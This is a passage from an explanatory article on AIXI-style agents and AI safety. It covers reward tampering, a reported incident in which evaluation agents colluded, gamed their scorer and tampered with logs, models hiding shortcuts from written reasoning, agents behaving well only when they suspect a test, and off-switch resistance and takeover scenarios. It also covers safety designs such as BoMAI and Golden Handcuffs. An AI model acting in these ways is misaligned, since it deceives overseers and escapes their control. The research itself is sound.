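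A system with a hidden long-term goal could also adopt a strategy of this kind, seeking reward only until it has a chance to pursue that goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* notes that such a system needs an extra reasoning step to recognize when seeking reward no longer serves its goal, and then stop. If the system never uses this step during training, it might lose it and simply seek reward, which would make it closer to AIXI than to the patient deceiver on Wyeth's list.

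### Agents that tried to understand their scorer

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity evaluation, but they communicated with one another, and many joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by Redwood Research and the evaluator METR. The agents soon found a general way to cheat, then spent days working together to get the scorer to accept their cheating. They also tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators inferred that the agents' motive was to understand how the scorer worked.

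The agents spent days researching a scoring system, which a fixed habit of taking shortcuts would not explain. Cohen expected capable agents to investigate their scorer in this way. The agents also pursued a score in an evaluation, which is not necessarily a reward used to update a model's weights. This suggests that they had learned to pursue good scores in general rather than the particular reward used to train them.

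The evidence about the agents' motives is less reliable than the evidence about their actions. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so an agent's record of its own reasoning could be false. The agents also differed. The investigation's LessWrong post describes one that called another agent's conduct malicious and declined to take part. If they had all been maximising the same score, as AIXI would, refusing would make sense only if the agent expected joining to lower its score.

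Researchers often infer a model's motives from its written reasoning, and training can make that reasoning less informative. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) discusses an argument that some information must appear in a model's written reasoning, but notes that this doesn't guarantee people can understand it. If developers penalise a model for taking shortcuts and the penalty accidentally applies to its written reasoning, the model might discuss fewer shortcuts and take more without mentioning them.

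A model that understood the penalty and wanted to avoid it would start hiding its shortcuts. But policy gradient updates could produce the same pattern without any such intention, by making sentences about shortcuts less likely while leaving many of the shortcuts in place. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change what the model believes about the penalty and see whether it starts mentioning its shortcuts again.

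## Safety designs built on AIXI

Several researchers who warn about AIXI-like agents have also tried to design safer ones. Their designs keep AIXI's broad hypothesis class, so the agent can still learn almost any environment, but make one premise of the takeover argument false.

| Premise of the risk arguments | Design that removes it |
|---|---|
| The agent gains from events far in the future and far from its computer | Boxed myopic AI |
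| The agent tries an unfamiliar plan whenever the average result looks good | Pessimistic agent, Golden Handcuffs |
| The agent maximises a reward signal | Other utility functions, imitation |
| The agent may behave in any way that earns reward | Reward-seeking that stays close to a trusted policy |

Most of these designs rely on a mentor, which is a person or trusted program that can choose an action in the agent's place. The main theorems also assume that the agent initially assigns some probability to the truth about its environment, its mentor or both.

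### An agent that cares only about the present episode

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a boxed myopic agent called BoMAI. It works in episodes:

1. A human operator enters a sealed room with a computer in its wall, and the door locks.
2. The agent prints text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1.
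3. The agent chooses its text to maximise reward in the current episode only, using the one world model it considers most probable.
4. When the operator presses a button to leave, the agent receives zero reward for any remaining steps. Only then does the door open.

In the earlier takeover example, the agent gave up 10 steps of reward and made up for it over the next 90. BoMAI has no later steps in which to recover lost reward, because it cannot affect anything outside the room until the door opens, and by then it has received all the reward it is designed to maximize. Power over the outside world is therefore useless to it, even if it can work out exactly how to gain that power.

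In some episodes a human mentor chooses the text instead, and this happens more often when the agent expects to learn a lot from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that these episodes become rare and that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect, but have not proved, that the agent will do far better than the mentor, because people miss much of what they could learn from their observations.

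The proximal model of reward is also a problem for BoMAI, which might suspect that its reward is whatever number its computer's memory ends up holding. It could then trick the operator into starting an outside process that later alters the memory. Ordinary experience can't rule this model out, as in the camera example.

To make tampering models less likely, the designers use a prior that penalises memory. Each model has a fixed limit on the memory cells it can use while predicting an episode's rewards, and each cell added to that limit divides the model's weight by some factor. A tampering model needs extra cells because it must work out during the episode what the operator will do afterwards. If the factor is 100 and a tampering model needs three more cells than the correct one, the penalty reduces its weight by a factor of a million relative to the correct model. Memory used between episodes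 is not penalised, so a model can still keep track of a large and complicated world.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with a severe enough penalty on memory use, the agent will almost certainly settle on models in which outside events cannot affect the current episode's reward. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model without this property needs more memory than the true model. In support, they compared neural networks that did well on ten simple control tasks and found that the networks were generally larger for larger environments. They don't claim this settles the matter, and it falls well short of showing that models of tampering need more memory. A severe penalty could also slow learning, because it favours crude models over accurate ones that need more memory.

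The theorem applies only in the limit, so early on the agent might hold false beliefs about the door. It should soon learn from the mentor's episodes that rewards stop when the door opens. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

### Whether anyone could seal the box

The proposed room is a glass chamber inside two concrete shells, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the shells. An outer metal cage blocks radio waves. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation, killing the operator. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job less dangerous than coal mining and the cost well within the budget of a nation or a large company.

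Vibration is the hardest leak to stop, because the chamber needs solid supports and these transmit vibration. The paper suggests damping the vibrations and masking the rest with random noise, but it leaves the engineering unfinished. Its argument also mainly limits what the operator could signal. A builder would need a similar limit on what the computer could signal through its heat and power use.

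Even a perfect seal would not stop the agent from influencing the operator. BoMAI has a reason to give answers that are convincing but not necessarily correct. If people discover a mistake, they can use a separate episode to ask for the best argument against the next proposal. The agent gains nothing by defending its earlier work, so it should make that argument well. The agent might also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it high rewards. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing once outside. This works only if the operator recognises that the agent's advice is dangerous, and an agent that doesn't care about the outside world has no reason to point that out.

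The box also rules out much of what people want from AI. An agent that can act only through conversation in a sealed room could help design a factory but not run one. The operator has to judge the agent's work before leaving, so nobody can reward it for how well a plan turns out.

### An agent that plans for the worst

Some jobs require an agent to act in the world over long periods. For these, Cohen and Hutter propose in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* an agent that judges each plan by its worst plausible result. Designers choose a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The agent ranks its world models by probability and adds them to a list, starting from the top, until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$. It then follows the policy

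$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^{\beta}}V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

where $\mathcal M^{\beta}$ is the list and $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true. AIXI averages over its models, whereas this agent uses only the lowest value on the list.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.95 and the agent has three models. All of them give a familiar action a value of 0.6. For a novel action, the optimistic model predicts 0.9, the moderate model 0.7, and the disaster model 0. The optimistic model is three times as likely as the moderate one.

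| Probability of the disaster model | Novel action: average | Novel action: worst case on the list | AIXI's choice | Pessimistic agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.43 | 0 | Familiar | Familiar |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0 | Novel | Familiar |
| 6% | 0.80 | 0 | Novel | Familiar |
| 4% | 0.82 | 0.7 | Novel | Novel |

AIXI tries the novel action once the disaster model's probability falls below about 29%. With $\beta$ at 0.95, the pessimistic agent waits until that probability is below 5%. The other two models then together exceed 95%, so the agent drops the disaster model from its list and ignores it completely, even if the chance of disaster is still 4%.

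Everyday events can lower the disaster model's probability only if the model predicts them wrongly. If it is wrong only about the novel action, somebody other than the agent has to try that action to refute it. At each step, the agent picks one world model and one model of its mentor at random, according to their probabilities. It defers to the mentor if, under these models, the mentor's expected reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin. If it picks the optimistic model and a mentor who would take the novel action, the mentor's advantage is 0.3. With a margin drawn evenly from 0 to 2, the agent then hands over control 15% of the time. If the mentor takes the action safely, that refutes the disaster model.

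The safety theorem rests on the same kind of model. For any event $E$ that has never happened, such as the agent disabling its operators, one can construct a model that matches the true world except that reward falls to zero forever once $E$ occurs. Until then, this model fits the evidence exactly as well as the true one. If it stays on the agent's list of models, any plan that causes $E$ has a worst case of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or, if every plan has a worst case of zero, asks the mentor. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior used a similar threat of "hell" to stop AIXI from exploring, but here the designers want the threat to deter the agent.

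The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of the true world and $c_E$ is the twin's initial probability divided by that of the true world. The agent's designers don't need to know what $E$ is. They do need to trust the mentor not to cause it, and a program must be able to recognise it within the time and memory allowed to the agent's models.

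This guarantee requires extreme pessimism. Suppose that the true world starts with a probability of 50%, perhaps after a long period under the mentor, and that the twin takes 10 extra bits to describe. To keep the chance of causing $E$ below 1%, $\beta$ must be at least 0.999995.

Such an agent could still be useful. Cohen and Hutter prove that it eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less. It can also outperform the mentor. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that people often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real, so even a 99% pessimistic agent could outperform many human mentors. That is plausible, but far fewer patterns are 99.9995% likely to be real, so an agent pessimistic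 enough to be safe may be far too pessimistic to have this advantage.

### How pessimism discourages tampering

The argument that advanced agents will intervene in their reward assumes that they will test where their reward comes from if the test sacrifices little of it. A pessimistic agent might not run such a test. In the box and camera example, doing the usual work is worth 600 points under both models. Testing the models by holding up the slip of paper is worth 1,000 if the proximal model is true, but 599.4 if the distal model is true. AIXI runs the test if it assigns the proximal model a probability above 0.15%. The pessimistic agent compares the worst cases, 600 and 599.4, and keeps working.

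This holds however likely the proximal model is, as long as the distal model stays on the list, which it might not if its description is too long. Cohen and Hutter offer a similar argument about wireheading, but only as motivation. They write that "in the spirit of pessimism" reassuring arguments should meet a higher standard than worrying ones.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar effect without a list of models. The agent maximises expected reward, as AIXI does. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also includes worlds with a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is very large. After long experience of good rewards, the agent therefore has little to gain from a change and a great deal to lose.

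Suppose the agent earns 0.9 a step and a novel plan would raise this to 1, with a probability $p$ of receiving the worst reward forever. If the worst reward is 0, the plan is worthwhile when $1-p>0.9$, so the agent accepts a risk of up to 10%. If $L$ is 999, it is worthwhile only when

$$1-1000\,p>0.9,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p<0.01\%$$

The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the value it expects from its best plan falls to −1 or below. With $L$ at 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent ruin is enough to trigger a handover. Mentors also take over at random times, less often as time goes on, so that the agent can learn from what they do.

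The design has two guarantees. In the long run, the agent performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, at all but a shrinking fraction of steps. And if $L$ is large enough, the agent never causes an event that a short program can recognise until a mentor has caused it. The condition is

$$L\ge2^{K(E)+C}$$

where $K(E)$ is the length of the program in bits and $C$ is a constant. The proof works because a universal prior always gives some weight to the idea that everything changes at a moment with a short description, such as "the first time $E$ happens".

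These guarantees improve on those of the pessimistic agent, which included no rate of learning and had a safety bound that depends on the environment's complexity. But $L$ grows very quickly with the number of bits needed to recognise the event. Even ignoring $C$, an event that takes 30 bits requires $L$ to be about a billion, and one that takes 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of ordinary text, requires a number with more than 300 digits. The description of the event doesn't have to match the catastrophe exactly, which allows a smaller $L$. It can be any simple description that covers the catastrophe and that no mentor ever satisfies.

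A larger $L$ could also mean more work for the mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of safety handovers is at most $\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $L$ is a billion, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the true world has an initial probability of $2^{-100}$, this bound is about 7 trillion. The actual number could be far lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a workload that people could manage.

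Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the agent cannot tell good novelty from bad. If some achievement is beyond every mentor and has a simple description, the agent may never reach it. More adventurous mentors would help, but someone would have to show that they were safe. The agent might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who took over the original could be unable to stop it. Although building a successor would be unprecedented, the guarantee covers it only if a simple enough program can recognise it and no mentor does anything that fits the same description.

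### Agents that ignore their own off switch

A mentor is of little use if the agent stops the mentor from taking over. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied how people could interrupt an agent without giving it a reason to prevent or seek interruption. Ebtekar and Cohen group this work with designs in which an agent plans as though nobody will ever press its off switch, and so has no reason to guard the switch.

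However, the agent may still learn how people react. If it expects its operators to scrap a machine whose switch seems broken, it has a reason to act as if it were off when they press the switch. It would then receive less reward, so it might try to win the operators over or gain power over them. The Golden Handcuffs agent also plans as though it will never give up control. Ebtekar and Cohen expect it to be more robust because its own estimate of danger triggers the handover, but they have not proved that it would never work around its mentors.

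### Replacing reward with another goal

All the agents described so far maximise a number they receive from outside, so they could still have a reason to tamper with it. In their work on value under ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to goals that are not sums of rewards, using a utility function that scores the agent's whole history of actions and observations. They prove that a best policy exists for every utility function that is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make little difference to the score.

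This condition rules out some goals that sound harmless. Suppose an agent may take a cake once, and its utility is $1-1/n$ if it takes the cake at step $n$ and 0 if it never does. The agent can always do better by waiting one more step, but it gets 0 if it waits forever, so no best policy exists.

Within this limit, designers could keep AIXI's method of learning and change its goal. The framework covers knowledge-seeking agents, agents that gain nothing more after reaching a certain total, and agents whose goals depend on their own actions as well as their observations. An agent that receives no reward signal has none to seize. Similarly, current-reward-function optimisation gives an agent no benefit from replacing its reward function.

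However, a designer still has to write the function. The framework makes it possible to state the right goal precisely but provides no way to find it. The function takes in records of camera images and motor commands, so a designer who wants healthy patients or clean rivers must specify which records count as success. If the function depends only on the images, the agent can still fake them. Even a better function may leave the agent with a reason to seek power, as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model.

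### Imitation with a right to ask

An agent that copies a trusted person doesn't need a formula for what that person values. But copying errors can accumulate. One mistake can lead to a situation the person never faced, where the agent has nothing to copy.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, deal with this by having the imitator underestimate the probability of every action:

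1. The agent keeps a set of models of the demonstrator. A model qualifies if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all likelier models.
2. For each action, the agent takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
3. It acts with those probabilities. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose one model gives a 70% chance that the demonstrator will turn left and a 30% chance that the demonstrator will turn right, while another gives each a 50% chance. The agent turns left 50% of the time, turns right 30% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 20%. If one plausible model gives zero probability to the demonstrator taking an action, the agent won't take that action unaided. Cohen recommended this scheme as a defense against hostile hypotheses.

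In a small simulation, the demonstrator recommended restaurants to three clients, who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. The agent started with about half a million models of the demonstrator's choices. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which required a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator's requests for help become rarer and that events that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge. Unlike earlier results, theirs do not require an environment that restarts after each mistake. The true model of the demonstrator stays in the imitator's set of models forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is the true model's initial probability. If $w$ is 0.001 and $\alpha$ is 0.00001,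 this lower bound is 99%.

The formal limit on requests is very loose. With those numbers and only two possible actions, it allows the cubes of the request probabilities to add up to about $5\times10^{19}$. The simulation did far better, but one of its models was exactly correct, and in many real settings no model of a person will be. The imitator also gains nothing from being cleverer than its demonstrator. For example, copying a doctor's choices is unlikely to produce cures that no doctor has found.

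### Why staying close to an imitator can fail

A common way of training language models tries to get more than imitation without losing its safety. After pretraining, developers reward the network for good answers while penalising it for moving too far from the original network. They measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\mathbb E_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(\text{actions})}{\beta(\text{actions})}\right]$$

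Here $\pi$ is the new policy and $\beta$ is now the original, or base, policy. A new policy has an infinite penalty if it sometimes does something the base policy never does. KL divergence is therefore a better safeguard than total variation distance, another common measure. Under total variation distance, only reward-maximising actions become more likely.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this safeguard can fail when the base policy only predicts what a trusted person would do. A careful predictor can't rule out actions merely because it has never seen them. Suppose the person would never delete the company's records, but the predictor gives this a 1% chance in some new situation. A policy that deletes them 1% of the time in that situation gets no penalty for diverging from the predictor, although its divergence from the person's behavior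 is infinite.

An agent that seeks reward can deliberately exploit such doubts. For every model of the person, there is a second model that predicts the same behaviour until some unprecedented event, and then predicts whatever actions earn the most reward. If the second model takes 50 extra bits to describe, it starts with at least $2^{-50}$ of the original model's weight, and no evidence from before the event can reduce that share. Switching to the behaviour it predicts therefore adds at most about 50 bits of divergence in total, however long the agent continues. If developers allow an average of 0.001 bits per action, an agent that takes 100,000 actions can diverge by 100 bits.

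The pessimistic agent was safe because it took a model of this kind seriously, but here doing so allows dangerous behaviour. More data hardly helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

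They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a teacher and another a student. The teacher received reward when a separate program judged the student's replies to be positive, and it had a total divergence limit of 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

The trained teacher learned to stay silent. The student then tended to stay silent too, and the judging program gave empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. Silence was unlikely at first, so the teacher used most of its budget to start it. After that, the base model assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing used little more of the budget. For example, if the base model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting the pattern and then continues it 99% of the time, 101 silent turns use only about 7.9 nats.

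Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the conversations and preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat teacher about 85% of the time, and to the 20-nat teacher about 89% of the time. With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the base model does in only one in 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,026 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence.

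The experiment shows that a reward-seeking network can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show. It doesn't show the full danger in the theorem, where the behaviour is simple because it is the best way to get reward. A commenter on the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggested also checking whether a summary of the whole conversation looks normal. This might catch a silent teacher, but the commenter noted that it would need testing.

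### Regularising to a pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator from 2021 as the base policy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its models assigns, so as long as the true model of the demonstrator is among them, it never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. A policy within a given distance of this imitator is therefore at least as close to the demonstrator. The reward-seeking twins can no longer raise the probability of their behaviour, because the true model gives it little or none. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

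If the plausible models disagree too much, no policy may fit within the budget, and the agent has to stop and ask for help. The design also limits how far an agent can surpass people. Cohen and colleagues aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" and say they have no plan for the best possible performance. Such an agent could still be very valuable, since it can choose the best of many things a person might do far more consistently than the person does. But if a developer removed the safeguard, the agent would never stop to ask and could use strategies that no person would try. These safe agents might therefore lose out to unsafe ones unless something other than performance favours them.

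### From the theorem to a neural network

No theorem in this group applies directly to a trained network, because the proofs need the agent to keep exact probabilities for an enormous set of models, and a network usually gives just one prediction. An obvious substitute is an ensemble of networks that asks for help when their predictions disagree. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. Networks trained on the same data could all confidently make the same mistake, and the ensemble would then not ask for help when it should.

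Ebtekar and Cohen are more hopeful. They cite research suggesting that large networks favour simple explanations, much as the universal prior does, and other work that trains networks to be pessimistic in a different context. If networks do approximate the ideal, existing methods might be enough to build something like Golden Handcuffs.

Wyeth's point about constant factors implies that extra caution can make up for a network that somewhat underestimates the probability of a disaster. But if the network's predictions leave out the disaster entirely, no setting of $\beta$ or $L$ will help. Training does not guarantee that a network will predict the disaster, whereas AIXI's hypothesis class always includes a model that does.

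The network would also have to act on its estimates. If Turner is right that training often produces habits and drives rather than a goal of getting reward, a large negative number in the reward range might not affect what the system does in a new situation. Asking for help is easier to transfer to neural networks, because a separate program can compare the predictions of several networks and call a person when they differ. This would work whatever goals training had produced, but it would miss any danger that none of the networks predicted.

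## What universal-AI researchers think of the risk, and their dispute with other alignment researchers

In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth says that researchers in universal AI generally take existential risk seriously, meaning the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future. Wyeth doesn't know whether studying AIXI makes people worried or whether worried people are more likely to study it, but guesses the second. If so, the researchers' concern is only weak evidence that the theory implies danger. The researchers also disagree with one another. One pioneer expects superintelligent machines to ignore people, while a younger researcher wants governments to ban some kinds of machine.

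### Hutter and Schmidhuber

In his 2005 book, Hutter wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents may manipulate or threaten their human teachers to get more reward. He called this a general sociological problem that successful AI will cause, not one specific to AIXI. He said AIXI might hack its reward directly if there were no people to manipulate, but thought it would probably resist because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long term. He thought most people avoid hard drugs for a similar reason. After a talk in 2010, he said he could prove that AIXI would not wirehead in some cases, though not in all.

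The comparison with drugs is weak because drugs damage the person who takes them, whereas an agent that tampers with its reward signal can leave its other sensors alone and go on protecting itself. But when a LessWrong reader asked Hutter about a claim attributed to him, that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward button, he replied, "I never said that. These are mainly open questions."

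Hutter's 2012 article *Can Intelligence Explode?* is mostly about what a rapid growth of intelligence would mean. He distinguishes this from a growth in speed. If a simulated society and everything in it ran twice as fast, its members would notice no change, although people outside would. He also considers how superintelligence would affect the value of life and whether intelligence has an upper limit. A speaker at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on superhuman AI, had already used AIXI to raise the question of a limit. According to The New Atlantis, the speaker also claimed that the theory could help determine whether a superintelligence would be benevolent or would want to assimilate everyone. The theory alone can't settle that, because AIXI's behavior depends on its rewards and opportunities.

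Hutter's later papers are more pessimistic about agents like AIXI. He co-wrote the 2022 argument that such agents would intervene in their reward, and a 2025 paper predicting that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense. But in 2025 he and Cohen also argued that machines trained only to imitate people are probably existentially safe. These papers suggest he thinks the danger depends heavily on the kind of agent people build.

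Jürgen Schmidhuber worked with Hutter and Legg at IDSIA, the Swiss AI institute where Legg did his thesis research. In a 2015 question-and-answer session on Reddit, Schmidhuber said there was probably no lasting way to control creative systems much smarter than people. But he hoped there would be few conflicts, because very intelligent machines might be mostly interested in one another, just as people are mostly interested in other people rather than in ants. In a 2023 interview with the Guardian, he again predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence and take little interest in people.

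An agent with no interest in people could still harm them if it wanted their resources. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent takes the resources from a region it doesn't care about whenever they are useful enough elsewhere. Schmidhuber's hope therefore requires machines that are uninterested in people's land and energy as well as in people.

### Legg, Leike and Orseau

Legg ended his 2008 thesis by arguing that even a small chance of truly intelligent machines in the foreseeable future was enough reason to prepare, because people who waited until the machines seemed imminent would have too little time to think the issues through. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He said the chance of human extinction soon after human-level AI was maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate. In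 2023 he signed a public statement that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

His forecasts of when such AI will arrive have been much steadier. In 2011 he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. In a December 2025 interview he gave roughly the same odds for "minimal AGI", an AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can. The news site Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* that on 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%. These forecasts do not measure danger, but they leave little time for the preparation he asked for in 2008.

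Leike moved from AIXI theory to aligning trained systems, and in 2023 began co-leading a team at OpenAI that worked on controlling superintelligence. That year Leike put the probability of an AI catastrophe between 10% and 90%. Leike resigned in May 2024, publicly complaining that the company was neglecting safety in favour of products, and then joined Anthropic.

Orseau described a disagreement about what an agent would do after seizing the remote control for its own reward. It might press the button forever, since no other plan could earn more. It might build a spaceship and fly somewhere it could press the button on solar power. Or it might kill everyone so that nobody could switch it off. As with other wireheaded agents, the answer depends on whether it thinks anything could still take its reward away. Orseau's later work with Armstrong on agents that people can interrupt deals with one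 source of conflict between such an agent and the people who might switch it off.

### Cohen's proposal for a law

Cohen has gone furthest in turning the theory into policy. In January 2023 he told a committee of the British Parliament that superhuman AI could kill everyone, and compared it to a dog trained with treats that finds the treat cupboard. *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, which Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell published in *Science* in April 2024, proposes banning developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, meaning agents that choose their actions for their effects over a long period. It also proposes that governments strictly control the resources needed to build them.

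The five researchers prefer a ban to safety tests because they think tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. The takeover example from earlier can illustrate why. Complying was worth 34.7 points and attempting a takeover was worth 63. Now suppose the agent gives probability $q$ to being in a test, where an attempt would fail and earn nothing. It attempts the takeover only if

$$63\,(1-q)>34.7,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad q<45\%$$

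An agent that thinks there is a 60% chance it is being tested will behave well and pass. To see what it would do with a real opportunity to misbehave, the testers must persuade it that the opportunity is probably real. They could do that by giving it a real one, but then the test would be dangerous.

Part of the proposal rests on the argument that a reward-maximising agent has an incentive to remove people from the process if it expects them to withhold some of its reward. Cohen et al. extend this argument to long-term planners with other goals, which could also have reasons to deceive people and escape their control. Turner's objection that training may not produce agents that pursue reward therefore weakens the first part but not the second. Neither part would apply to a system made of habits and short-lived drives.

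A regulator would find it hard to tell which trained systems plan over long periods, since a network can do so without any visible planning step. A broadly worded ban might also cover agents that researchers designed to be safer, such as the pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs, because both plan far ahead.

### The 2003 exchange

Yudkowsky was using AIXI to argue about safety in 2003, on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence. His main opponent was Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Novamente. Goertzel thought researchers would learn how to give an AI good morals largely by experimenting with one, though he accepted that they might need a systematic theory. Yudkowsky thought that researchers without such a theory would not notice they needed one until it was too late.

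He gave the example of a programmer who believes that morality comes from rational self-interest and that an AI can improve only slowly. The programmer builds a completely selfish AI and teaches it that cooperation benefits it. While the AI is weak, this is true, so every observation confirms the programmer's theory. Once it is far more intelligent than people, the AI offers to design a better antibiotic if it is allowed to experiment with proteins. It uses that access to escape control and eventually converts the solar system into computers.

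Goertzel could reply that Novamente would be different, because nobody had fully specified it. AIXI left no such room, and Yudkowsky called it an "acid test" for intuitions about safety. He made two claims:

- Some physically possible problems are easy for humans, yet AIXI-tl, the computable version of AIXI, cannot solve them even in principle.
- Goertzel's strategy for moral training would wipe out humanity if someone applied it to AIXI, and Goertzel had not noticed.

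Yudkowsky asked him to accept the second as a "practice loss", which would show that he was not yet ready to build a superhuman AI.

Goertzel rejected the first claim when Yudkowsky announced it. He also replied that he had not thought hard about AIXI, and that what he noticed about it in a few spare moments was little evidence of what his team would notice in a system they knew well. That is a reasonable defence of his team, but it does not show that the training strategy was safe. Yudkowsky's position also had a weakness, because he said much of it rested on a large body of theory he had not published.

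Legg guessed that the unsolvable problem involved mathematical statements like Gödel's, which are true but unprovable within a given system. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that if a questioner punished AIXI-tl for wrong answers about such statements, it would work out how the questioner judged them and would probably do far better than people. His example was AIXI-tl playing a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. AIXI-tl defects because it cannot represent itself and so misses the connection between its choice and its copy's.

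Wei Dai asked whether game theorists accepted the reasoning that would make two copies of an agent cooperate. Yudkowsky answered with what he called the Golden Law, under which an agent should evaluate a choice as if every sufficiently similar decision process were making the same choice. An entirely selfish agent could follow this rule, because the copy's cooperation benefits the agent.

The exchange did not settle the dispute. In 2011 a LessWrong reader asked whether Yudkowsky had ever posted his planned critique of AIXI, and another could only point to the 2003 messages. One participant objected to judging minds on a few hand-picked games, since other games would make the same features look useless or harmful. Another replied that the prisoner's dilemma was not an obscure choice. Soares's games later made the case about AIXItl more precise, but they also concern the agent's performance.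 The claim about moral training matters more for safety, and it depends only on the agent pursuing reward and becoming able to seize it.

Other members of the list were more interested in whether anyone could make AIXItl practical. In *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a collection of their remarks hosted on Hutter's website, one contributor objects that the program must try every other program up to a given length before it finds the best. Another thinks it may need little enough computation in practice to reach human-level intelligence on ordinary chips.

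### Why MIRI built other theories

MIRI grew out of the institute where Yudkowsky worked in 2003. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* sets three challenges: build an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, specify beneficial goals formally, and make sure the agent cooperates while its programmers correct its design. AIXI meets none of them, which makes it a clear example of what the programme was meant to prevent. It pursues the reward signal rather than the goal behind it, leaves the choice of reward to someone else, and has reason to resist a correction that would lower its reward.

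An AIXI with a better goal would still not have satisfied MIRI. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger, who presents Yudkowsky's view along with his own, says AIXI fails as a foundation because it is dualist, not because it is uncomputable. MIRI wanted to work on problems that would remain complicated even with unlimited computing power. The Alignment Forum's page on *AIXI* describes the model as the border between those problems and the ones that unlimited computing power would make simple.

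Its researchers therefore developed theories for situations that AIXI leaves out. Logical induction, published in 2016, gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A machine with limited computing power may have to guess the trillionth digit of π before it has time to calculate it, whereas AIXI never has to guess the result of a calculation. Functional decision theory develops the idea behind the Golden Law. It recommends the choice that would be best if every process running the same reasoning made it.

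Work within universal AI also weakened the case for treating AIXI as an ideal. Hutter had shown that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In 2015 Leike and Hutter proved that when the class contains all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that always takes the same action. This is because for any policy, some environment rewards exactly that behaviour and punishes departures from it. They concluded that their results undermined all existing claims that AIXI was optimal.

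Orseau and Ring complained in 2012 that none of the earlier work could count as a practical theory of AI, because it ignored the limits of real computers. A critic on LessWrong argued that AIXI doesn't quite capture what alignment researchers need, and that building a safe AI involves more than approximating AIXI ever more closely. Few universal-AI researchers would dispute that, but they and other alignment researchers disagree about whether to repair AIXI or start with a different approach.

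### Wyeth's case for returning to AIXI

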